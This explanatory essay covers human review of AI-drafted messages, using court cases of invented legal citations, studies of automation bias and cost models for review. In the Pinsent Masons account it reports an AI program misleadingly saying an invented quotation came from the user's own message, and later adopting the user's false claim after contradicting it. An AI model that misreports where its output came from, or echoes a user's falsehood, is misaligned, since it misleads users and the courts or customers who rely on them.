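Shortly after noon on 30 March, Lawyer A sent the draft letter to Poulton and to Steven Cottee, a partner with over 25 years' experience. Cottee replied at 1.10pm that it looked "good to go". He later told the court that he had taken the quotation at face value. Poulton approved the letter at 2.10pm and explained afterwards that she had given it only a cursory review because Cottee had checked it.

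Two experienced lawyers had approved the letter without opening the rule. The second approval added little because it relied on the first. Mullen concluded that if either had checked the quotation, they would have seen that the letter could not be sent as written. The court made no final findings of fact in its ruling and had no statement from Lawyer A.

Mullen asked in April where the words had come from. Lawyer A pasted the whole of Rule 12.37 into the AI program that had invented them. Once it had the full text, the program correctly stated in its first reply that the quoted wording was not in the rule, and recommended admitting this frankly. The firm's second letter nevertheless described the invented text as a "summary conclusion" drawn from several parts of the rule. Poulton approved that letter too, without referring it to Cottee.

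Mullen wrote that an accurate explanation and an apology might have ended the matter, apart from costs. Instead, Mullen publicly admonished the firm, Cottee and Poulton. The firm had already referred itself to the solicitors' regulator.

### Losing a well-founded doubt

Poulton had once looked for an express power to release liquidators and found none. When Lawyer A sent her the quotation, she thought the junior lawyer had found something she had missed. The quotation seemed plausible because courts had granted such releases in her other cases. The invented rule had a precise number and convincing legal wording, so she trusted it over her own research.

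Lawyer A seems to have had doubts as well. At 2.27pm, after both approvals, Lawyer A asked the program again for the exact wording. It repeated the invented text with another warning, tried to look up the rule, and failed. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation came from, the program answered that it came from Lawyer A's own message. This was misleading, because Lawyer A had asked for the supposed power to be in the letter only after the program had invented the text.

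Lawyer A then called the text a paraphrase. The program strongly recommended checking the rule, which would take "a few minutes". Nine minutes later, at 2.51pm, Lawyer A sent the letter. The quotation marks were gone, but the text was still in italics after the words "which provides as follows". The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* had made much the same change.

In April, Lawyer A claimed that the first letter hadn't presented the text as a quotation. The program contradicted the claim, but then included it in its next draft. A professional looking for reassurance can get it even from a model that has just given them sound advice.

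One case can't show how often a model's answers lead professionals to drop correct doubts. The trial with 44 doctors is relevant because they chose when to consult a model that was sometimes wrong, but the trial's main result is about the accuracy of their reasoning, not how often they abandoned a correct view.

### The Crown Prosecution Service

False citations can also survive when several people handle them in turn. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, Sweeting (2026) describes how the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, cited two nonexistent cases in a document of 3 June 2025 opposing appeals against extradition. Nine days later, a barrister for the same side repeated both cases in a second document. The court then gave permission for the appeals without anyone noticing that the cases did not exist.

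The CPS told the court that the citations had probably come from AI. It said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing. Managers then reviewed 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found generally good work and no similar problems. That record would probably have led a colleague to trust the document. Legal Futures quotes a commentary by Lee, a barrister, on how the false cases moved from one document to the next and then got through the permission stage.

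The barrister discovered the problem shortly before the hearing in February 2026, after failing to find the cases. The appellants' lawyers also failed to find them at about the same time. In its letter of explanation, the CPS wrongly told the court that the barrister had not noticed until the other side complained. It corrected this in June.

It had also assured the court that the risk of another incident was low. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented precedent in a different case. The precedent had apparently come from an AI answer in an internet search.

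### Local counsel

Out-of-state lawyers in US federal courts often work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court who may sign and file their documents. Local counsel can therefore be the last human reviewer of a text they had no part in writing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a brief cited authorities that AI had invented. Local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and the two other lawyers had violated professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

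A ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) describes a similar failure in more detail. A new lawyer at a New York firm used AI while helping to prepare a memorandum. The senior lawyer did not read the cases it cited and asked local counsel to sign and file it. The judge's staff caught the false citations, which numbered at least eight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

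The senior lawyer, who had blamed the schedule and dismissed the new lawyer, had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity. Local counsel, who had accepted responsibility and taken a course on AI ethics, had to send the decision and his firm's AI policy to a group of local lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports the judge's reminder that local counsel have their own duties under Rule 11, the federal rule that makes lawyers answerable for what they sign.

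None of these errors was hard to detect. The judge in London, the barrister, the appellants' lawyers and the court staff in Philadelphia all found them by looking for the source. The lawyers who approved the documents had read them without checking the sources.

Courts have people who look things up, though Mullen pointed out that an uncontested application has no opponent to do this. Most customers are in a weaker position than a judge because they can't check the company's payment system to see whether a promised refund is real.

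### Remedies

Training and written warnings are the easiest remedies, but the evidence that they work is weak. Pinsent Masons' AI policy already warned that output could be "entirely fabricated" and required staff to check it, but Poulton told the court that she was unaware of AI hallucinations at the time.

Mullen wanted junior lawyers to tell their supervisors whether they had used AI and whether they had checked the result. If Lawyer A had done so, the first letter would probably not have gone out as it did. However, the experiment with identical advice from an AI system and a human expert suggests that an "AI-drafted" label may not make people more careful. A note on what has and hasn't been checked is more useful. For example, an approver who reads "Nobody has compared this quotation with the rule" knows what to do next.

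*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment that directly supports highlighting doubtful claims. Business researchers at Accenture, a consulting firm, used a tool that marked possible errors and omissions in text from a language model. Their work became more accurate without taking them significantly longer.

Medical trials also suggest that people use such markings well when they can check them quickly. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A highlighted refund amount with a link to the payment record is similar, because the employee can check it quickly. But people may pay less attention to whatever the software hasn't marked.

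Another remedy is to ask for a person's judgment before showing them the model's. Sánchez recommends this order for diagnosis, but as a way of interpreting the evidence, not as a tested method. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that prompts to reflect can help people rely on AI appropriately.

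For a refund email, the employee could look up the amount and type it in before seeing the draft, and software could compare it with the amount in the draft. This forces the employee to open the record. This method suits single facts better than matters of opinion, where people may stick to their first answer, as the doctors with GPT-4 may have done.

Showing the source beside each claim removes the effort of finding it. The AI program in the Pinsent Masons case suggested attaching the rule to the letter, and anyone who did so would have had to open the rule. The source has to come from the database itself, because if the drafter supplies it, an invented rule may appear in the message and again as its own source. A source also differs from a model's explanation of why it is right. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from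 wrong ones.

The court cases suggest that an organisation could also make one named person responsible for opening each important source, instead of asking two people to approve the whole letter. At Pinsent Masons, this would have shown that the person responsible for Rule 12.37(5) had not read it. Nobody seems to have tested this measure on messages.

### Does a clean report make people less careful?

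An employee who sees that the reviewer reported no errors may check the draft less carefully. The nearest evidence is again from breast screening. Ten readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the readers were in much the same position as an employee reading a draft that the reviewer has wrongly passed.

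These figures can show what is at stake, as long as nobody takes them for a forecast. Suppose an employee working alone catches 71% of the errors in emails, but only 39% of those the reviewer has missed. Suppose also that the employee acts on every correct finding. With a reviewer that catches 27% of errors, like the fresh Claude sessions in Song's experiment, the two together would catch

$$0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.39 \approx 0.55$$

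or 55%, which is worse than the employee alone. The reviewer would have to catch more than about 52% for the combination to beat the employee's 71%. At 58%, the catch rate for specific errors in the Stanford study when the reviewer saw past exchanges, the total would be about 74%.

A good system can improve the overall result even if people become less careful. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the extra detections didn't come with more missed cancers.

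Skills may also fade over time. Four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it for routine use. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. Differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, an employee who relies on an AI reviewer every day could become worse at checking the messages it doesn't cover.

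Seeing errors makes people more cautious, but perhaps not by enough. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagram tasks, then let them bid for the chance to use it to win 50 cents. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively, a drop of less than a quarter for a fivefold increase in failures. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not care in checking its work, but an employee who sees only clean reports has even less reason to become cautious.

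The report may help employees more if it lists what was and was not checked, for example "refund amount matches the payment record; delivery date not checked, no record available". Employees can then see where their own knowledge is still needed, whereas "No errors found" encourages them to approve the message. To encourage employees to use that knowledge, an organisation could also ask them to check the most important claim themselves before they see any report.

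An employee who sees one message at a time can't tell how much the reviewer misses. Hundreds of US hospitals used a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge its overall record. An organisation can measure this by putting drafts with known errors through its normal approval process, with sending switched off, and comparing what employees catch with and without the reviewer's report.

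## Delay, cost and the choice of which messages to review

Every review delays a message and costs money to run, and some raise false alarms that an employee has to settle. An organisation that sends thousands of messages a day has to decide which ones are worth reviewing. The price of the model usually matters less to that decision than how often drafts are wrong, how much harm a wrong one does, and how much staff time the false alarms take.

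### Where the delay comes from

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a draft contains ten claims, and the reviewer takes 5 seconds to list them, 6 seconds to look up each one and 10 seconds to reach a verdict. If it looks them up one after another, the review takes

$$5 + 10 \times 6 + 10 = 75 \text{ seconds}$$

If the software starts all ten lookups at once, the review takes $5 + 6 + 10 = 21$ seconds. A draft that needs correcting takes 57 seconds, because the revision adds 15 seconds and the second check adds another 21. If one draft in five needs correcting, the average delay is $21 + 0.2 \times 36$, or about 28 seconds.

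The 21 seconds is a best case, because the reviewer has to wait for the slowest lookup. If one of the ten takes 20 seconds, the review takes 35. Some lookups also depend on others. For example, the reviewer may need an order number before it can find the refund. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a comparison of AI services that search for people, reports measured times for a similar process. Listing what to check took about 2 seconds per query, and checking it on the web took about 50. Running eight queries at a time cut the whole evaluation from 4.9 hours to about 1.2, only a fourfold gain.

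Lookups were also the main expense, at $0.75 of the $0.86 spent checking each query. A company's own database should be cheaper to search than the web, though somebody has to build the connection first.

### What deployed reviewers charge

Published prices for reviewing outgoing messages are scarce. The closest are for AI code reviewers, which companies sell at scale. Those prices apply to messages only by analogy.

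Anthropic's *Code Review* reports that a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Several agents look for different kinds of fault at the same time, and a further step tests their findings to remove false alarms. The price rises with the size of the change and the number of findings to test. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 84% of the company's own changes over 1,000 lines received findings, compared with 31% of those under 50 lines. The company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but precision may still be below 99% because an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

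Cursor, which makes a programming tool, sells a reviewer called Bugbot. According to Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*, an average review takes about 90 seconds, down from about five minutes, and finds 0.62 bugs. In a longer post with the same title, Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) add that 90% of reviews finish in under three minutes. Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) put the average price of a review at $1.00 to $1.50 shortly before the 22% cut. After the cut, each bug found costs roughly $1.25 to $1.90. A slower setting finds 35% more bugs.

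Anthropic charges at least ten times as much as Cursor, but the two companies have not published results on the same code, so nobody can tell from these figures how many more faults a customer would find by paying the higher price.

Checking a short text can cost far less. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that checking one citation against the article it cites costs about 1.1 cents, nearly all of it for finding the relevant passage. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one run of a system that answers questions and checks the answers cost about 1.7 cents. People audited the 606 claims the checker flagged and classed 284 as real errors and 235 as the checker's own mistakes. Settling those 235 would have cost a hospital much more than the model did. Keeping only the findings that a second model confirmed would have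 discarded 122 of the false alarms but also 50 of the real errors.

Anthropic's customers can choose to have every new version of a change reviewed, which multiplies the cost by the number of versions. Cursor lets customers limit a repeat review to what has changed. This is riskier for a letter, because correcting one paragraph can make another wrong.

When a customer reaches its monthly spending limit, Anthropic skips further code reviews and posts a notice. A programmer can still test the code, but an organisation that sends letters needs to decide in advance whether to hold them or send them unreviewed when the budget runs out.

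### Time spent by staff

The best evidence on how much time people spend reviewing AI drafts comes from studies of health professionals who receive drafted replies to patients. Most of these studies measure reading and editing, which can take much less time than checking every claim against the patient's record.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the system logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system who could start from an AI draft or write their own reply. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a difference of about 7%. But the professionals used drafts in only 19.4% of cases, and may have chosen them for the easier messages.

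The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message. Professionals who read a draft and then ignore it lose that time.

Other studies found smaller savings or none. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a pilot in which replies took 13 seconds less on average, but support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3. In another, clinicians felt less burdened but spent just as long reading and writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying.

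Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing. The research behind this warning, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages but did not measure how long editing or writing took. On one set of 300 messages, three small models without special adaptation wrote drafts in which only 7% of the content matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 26% of what the clinician had written. These figures probably overstate the editing needed, since a clinician may accept a good reply that differs from their own.

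Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks changing 75% of a draft may take longer than writing from scratch, and guesses that drafts become clearly worthwhile when physicians edit less than 30% of the text.

Better drafts should reduce this work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated how much editing drafts needed on a four-point scale, where lower is better. Drafts from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.46 and 1.41, while drafts from the tool built into the hospital's software scored 2.38. But impressions of effort can be misleading. Health staff in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* estimated that AI saved them about 26 minutes of documentation a day, yet their overall documentation burden did not differ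 significantly from that of colleagues who didn't use it.

### When errors are rare

A reviewer that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if few drafts are wrong. Suppose it catches 60% of wrong messages and flags 10% of correct ones. For every 1,000 messages, it would produce these results:

| Share of messages wrong | Wrong messages | Caught | False alarms | Flagged messages that are wrong |
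|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows. If a company switches from a drafter with a 5% error rate to one with a 1% error rate, the reviewer will be wrong about 94% of the messages it flags, and employees may conclude that it has got worse.

Flagged messages also wait for somebody to look at them. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer flags 125 of the 1,000 messages. If each waits two hours, the average wait across all 1,000 is 15 minutes, about 30 times the 28 seconds that the automated steps take. A company that wants faster replies should therefore look first at its queue of held messages.

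Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured this effect in *HALLMARK*, using models that checked academic references for fabrication without access to databases. They assume that about 2% of references are fabricated, which they consider realistic for conference papers. The table applies the models' measured catch and false-alarm rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated.

| Model | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Flags that are real |
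|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 223 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch about the same number of fabrications, but DeepSeek raises more than four times as many false alarms. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger conclude that the false-alarm rate largely determines whether a checker is usable, because people have to look at every flag.

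That rate depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model. Rewording the prompt changed it by 10 to 37 percentage points. Access to databases raised it about 3.4-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't contain it. A reviewer of letters could make the same mistake by treating "not found" in one system as proof that a claim is false. Four small Qwen models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did even worse, flagging 94% to 98% of genuine references, so a human would have had to check almost every reference anyway.

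### When review pays

A simple rule combines these quantities. Reviewing a type of message pays when

$$p \cdot r \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot h$$

Here $p$ is the share of messages that are wrong, $r$ is the catch rate, and $L$ is the loss from sending one wrong message. On the right, $c$ is the cost of one review, $f$ is the share of correct messages that the reviewer flags, and $h$ is the cost of a needless hold. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The right side is the average cost of the review and false alarms combined.

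Take the same reviewer, with $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, and suppose that a review costs $1 and a needless hold $10. The $1 is close to Cursor's price for reviewing code. The $10 is plausible for skilled staff, since at an assumed $100 an hour, the 331 seconds of a median reply in the New York study would cost about $9. If 5% of messages are wrong, review breaks even at

$$L = \frac{1 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 10}{0.05 \times 0.6} = \$65$$

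At 1% wrong, the same calculation gives about $332. Solving the rule for $p$ shows how often messages of each kind must be wrong before review pays:

| Loss from one wrong message | Review pays if more than this share is wrong |
|---|---|
| $20 | 15.4% |
| $65 | 5% |
| $332 | 1% |
| $5,000 | 0.07% |

A shop probably shouldn't pay $1 to review a note about opening hours, but a firm should review a contract offer even if the drafter is almost always right.

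The rule also helps a company decide what to improve. At a 1% error rate, halving the false alarms lowers the break-even loss from $332 to about $249. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% has almost the same effect. Cutting only the price of a review, from $1 to 2 cents, lowers the break-even loss to about $168. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from false alarms, which cheaper models can't reduce.

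Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, use a similar rule in content moderation, where a model classifies posts and the system can pass difficult ones to a person. They based the cost of human review on reviewers' hours and pay, and the cost of a mistake on the business lost when customers leave. Review cost about 64% as much as a mistake. At that ratio, sending a post to a person saves money only if the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong about it, even if the person never errs. Most business letters differ because a wrong letter usually costs far more than a review.

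### What the rule leaves out

The calculation depends on whose losses the company counts. Bachar and colleagues counted lost business. An airline doing the same might leave out the loss to a passenger who pays full fare because of a wrong answer and never complains. A company that takes its responsibility to customers seriously should include their losses in $L$, even those it will never have to pay for.

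An average loss can also hide rare disasters. In one pilot that Wang and Wang describe, staff changed a median of only 9% of the text in AI-written medical notes, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. Wang and Wang recommend stop rules, under which an organisation suspends the system after certain failures, however good its average results are. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts answering hypothetical cancer patients risked severe harm or death, and reviewing such drafts would be worth any plausible cost.

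The rule leaves out the cost of handling a real error, although somebody may have to correct the draft or consult a manager. Including this cost usually makes only a small difference. If handling costs $10 for each error caught, the break-even loss rises by the same amount, from $65 to $75 in the example.

Staff capacity can be a bigger problem. If settling a flag takes five minutes, the 125 flags from 1,000 messages take more than ten hours. A company with one employee for the job can't do this every day, even if each review is profitable under the rule. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that meaningful human review is possible only while the total time needed to review all the items stays within the available hours. Beyond that, people skip items or check them less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted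 more patents, which were less valid on average.

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone an overload. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical and concerns institutions such as courts and patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. A company could also prevent an overload by limiting how many AI drafts it produces.

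The rule also treats $r$ and $f$ as constants. Naito notes that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. An employee who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next finding too, even if it is right. The catch rate should therefore count only the errors that the reviewer flags and a person then acts on.

### Choosing by consequence and content

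An organisation can choose messages for review in several ways, and each misses different errors.

| Messages chosen by | Example | Errors likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient and reversibility | Every letter to a court or regulator | A serious claim in a routine message |
| Type of claim | Every message that states an amount or a deadline | Omissions, where there is no claim to trigger the review |
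| Drafter's uncertainty | Drafts whose facts change between attempts | Errors that the drafter repeats consistently |
| No selection | Every message | Errors outside the reviewer's records, or lost among false alarms |

Choosing messages by recipient and reversibility follows from the rule, because both affect $L$. Wang and Wang recommend that hospitals match the effort they put into measuring an AI system to its risk, scale and reversibility, and the same principle suits review. Scale also affects $L$. An error that costs each recipient $2 hardly matters in one email, but it costs $10,000 in a mailing to 5,000 people, and one review covers the whole mailing.

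This method can fail if software judges a message by its general purpose. The AI Village emails about Heifer's supposed endorsement, for example, looked like ordinary marketing. A rule based on claims would have selected them for review, because it would cover any statement about what another organisation has said or done. Amounts, legal references and other claims that need a source are also good triggers for review.

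The same method can reduce the work within a message. If the recipient might act on only three of its ten claims, the reviewer can look up three instead of ten. *Understanding before verifying* suggests that publishers could check high-priority citations rather than all of them. Anthropic lets customers exclude some files from code review and limit what is reported in others, for example to problems that are severe and almost certain. A company could similarly have the reviewer check every fact in a complaint response but only the date and place in an event reminder.

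Some important claims are hard to check without a source. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 caught every invented conference and every placeholder author name, but only 45% of references that listed the wrong authors for a real paper and 58% of references with a slightly altered title. A letter contains a similar error if it names a real account manager who isn't the customer's own. Messages with such details should go to a reviewer with access to the record, even if a cheaper reviewer has already passed them.

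Reviewing every message avoids the risk of choosing the wrong ones to review. Anthropic runs its code reviewer on nearly every change that its own engineers propose. In one of its examples, a one-line change that looked routine would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. The drawback of reviewing everything is that it produces many false alarms, especially among messages that are almost always right.

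A company that reviews only some messages should also check a random sample of the rest, to find out what its selection misses. If a careful check of 300 such messages finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because if the rate were 1%, a sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. Wang and Wang recommend combining random and targeted audits in hospitals, and recording how long the reviews take.

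### Choosing by uncertainty

Software can also select messages by how uncertain the drafting model seems. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but Bachar and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found such answers poorly calibrated and sensitive to wording. Other methods measure the model's behaviour instead.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The software collects, say, ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. If $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and there are $K$ groups, the score is

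$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k$$

Suppose a model drafts a refund email ten times. Six drafts promise the money within 5 days, three within 10 and one within 14. The score is about 0.90, using natural logarithms. If all ten promise 5 days, the score is zero, even if the policy is 14 days.

The zero score is a serious weakness for catching confident errors. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the method on seven sets of tasks at the bank BNY. Among questions the models got wrong, the share where all the answers fell into one group, and so scored zero, ranged from 39% on ambiguous general questions to 99% on financial summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard version of the method scored between 0.48 and 0.62 at separating GPT-5.4's right answers from its wrong ones.

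In the Pinsent Masons case, the AI program repeated its invented rule when asked again, so a check based on disagreement would probably have missed the error.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its words can reveal some of these cases. A model may write the same wrong year every time but give it a lower probability than the words around it. One such measure scored between 0.56 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4 in Pawar and colleagues' tests. But when all the answers agreed, 21% to 56% of the wrong ones, depending on the task, looked more certain than a typical correct one. Classifiers that combined both kinds of signal did best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but an organisation would have to train them on its own drafts with known errors.

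Pawar and colleagues also found that the methods caught many more errors on three of the task sets when they were allowed to wrongly flag up to 15% of correct answers, rather than 5%. The higher limit made little difference on financial summaries or on long questions about regulatory filings, the two task sets most like business correspondence.

Disagreement doesn't always indicate an error either. A model may give 6 or 12 as the number of jurors in a criminal trial, and both can be right because the number depends on the jurisdiction. For a letter, though, this kind of variation is a useful warning that the draft needs to specify which case applies.

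*HACK* (2025) also used semantic entropy and found that models make some errors with high certainty. These errors became more common when the models chose words less randomly. Companies often reduce randomness to keep their letters consistent, which may make semantic entropy a less useful signal.

Researchers often treat uncertainty and hallucination as the same thing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues. Only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty, although 23 of 24 authors surveyed agreed that the two should be separate. A company buying a "hallucination detector" should therefore ask whether the product compares claims with records or only estimates uncertainty.

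The safest use of uncertainty is to select additional messages for review, not to exempt those already selected for other reasons, such as a letter about a large payment. The cause of the uncertainty can also help decide who should see the message. Bachar and colleagues' system sends cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and uses cases that reveal gaps in the policy to improve it. For example, if a drafter can't tell whether a shop refunds opened items, clarifying the shop's rule may help more than correcting the email.

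### Cheap checks before expensive ones

An organisation can use a cheap check for some messages and a full review for others. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies when a system can rely on a cheap check and when it should pay for a stronger one. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the choice to several cheap checkers that differ in price and accuracy, with a reliable but expensive check in reserve.

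In an invented example of the trade-off, 50 of 1,000 messages are wrong. A quick check costing 5 cents per message clears 800 of them, including 10 wrong ones, and passes the other 200 to a reviewer that costs $1 per message. The reviewer catches 60% of the 40 remaining errors and wrongly flags 10% of the 160 correct messages.

| | Full review of all | Quick check first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | $1,000 | $250 |
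| False alarms, at $10 each | 95 ($950) | 16 ($160) |
| Total cost | $1,950 | $410 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 24 |

Full review of every message breaks even with no review once a wrong message costs $65. Compared with using the quick check first, it costs $1,540 more and catches six more errors, or about $257 for each extra error. If the quick check is available, a company whose errors cost $150 each should therefore use it first, and one whose errors cost $500 each should review everything. Likewise, the price of a second reviewer should be weighed only against the errors that the first one misses.

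Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested a two-stage system for detecting fabricated references. Rule-based software compared each reference with databases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99% of the fabricated references and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, about one in three flagged references would actually be fabricated, compared with one in ten for the same model used alone. The researchers developed the software alongside the benchmark, so they treat this performance as an upper limit. The approach also suits references unusually well, because public databases list most published papers.

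### Messages that cannot wait

Some messages do more good if they arrive quickly. A patient who may be pregnant while taking isotretinoin needs to hear at once that she should stop, and a warning about a stolen bank card becomes less useful with every purchase the thief makes. A customer in a live chat may leave during a 57-second silence.

Delay adds to both costs on the right side of the break-even rule. Suppose each minute of delay to a fraud warning costs the customer $3 on average. A 28-second automated review then costs $1.40 in delay, and a needless two-hour hold costs $360 on top of the employee's time. With the other numbers unchanged and 5% of warnings wrong, the break-even loss rises from $65 to about $1,250, almost entirely because of the holds. The bank could keep the automated review and have somebody available to settle findings within minutes, which is much safer than sending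 the warnings unchecked.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a related system at the University of California San Diego, which drafted replies only to patients' general questions and questions about refills, results and paperwork. On the day the researchers measured it, a draft took an average of 55 seconds to appear. If none was ready within the university's four-minute limit, the physician saw the patient's message without one. The limit therefore never caused the system to send an unchecked draft, because the patient's message went to a physician either way.

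If review has a time limit, the organisation needs an equally safe fallback for when time runs out. For urgent subjects, it can prepare short texts that an expert has approved in advance, such as an instruction to stop a drug and call a given number. The software can send the approved text immediately while the detailed reply goes through review. It can also send the part of a message that has passed review, as long as that part isn't misleading by itself. For example, a bank could confirm that it has blocked a card while the reviewer checks which payments the customer will get back.
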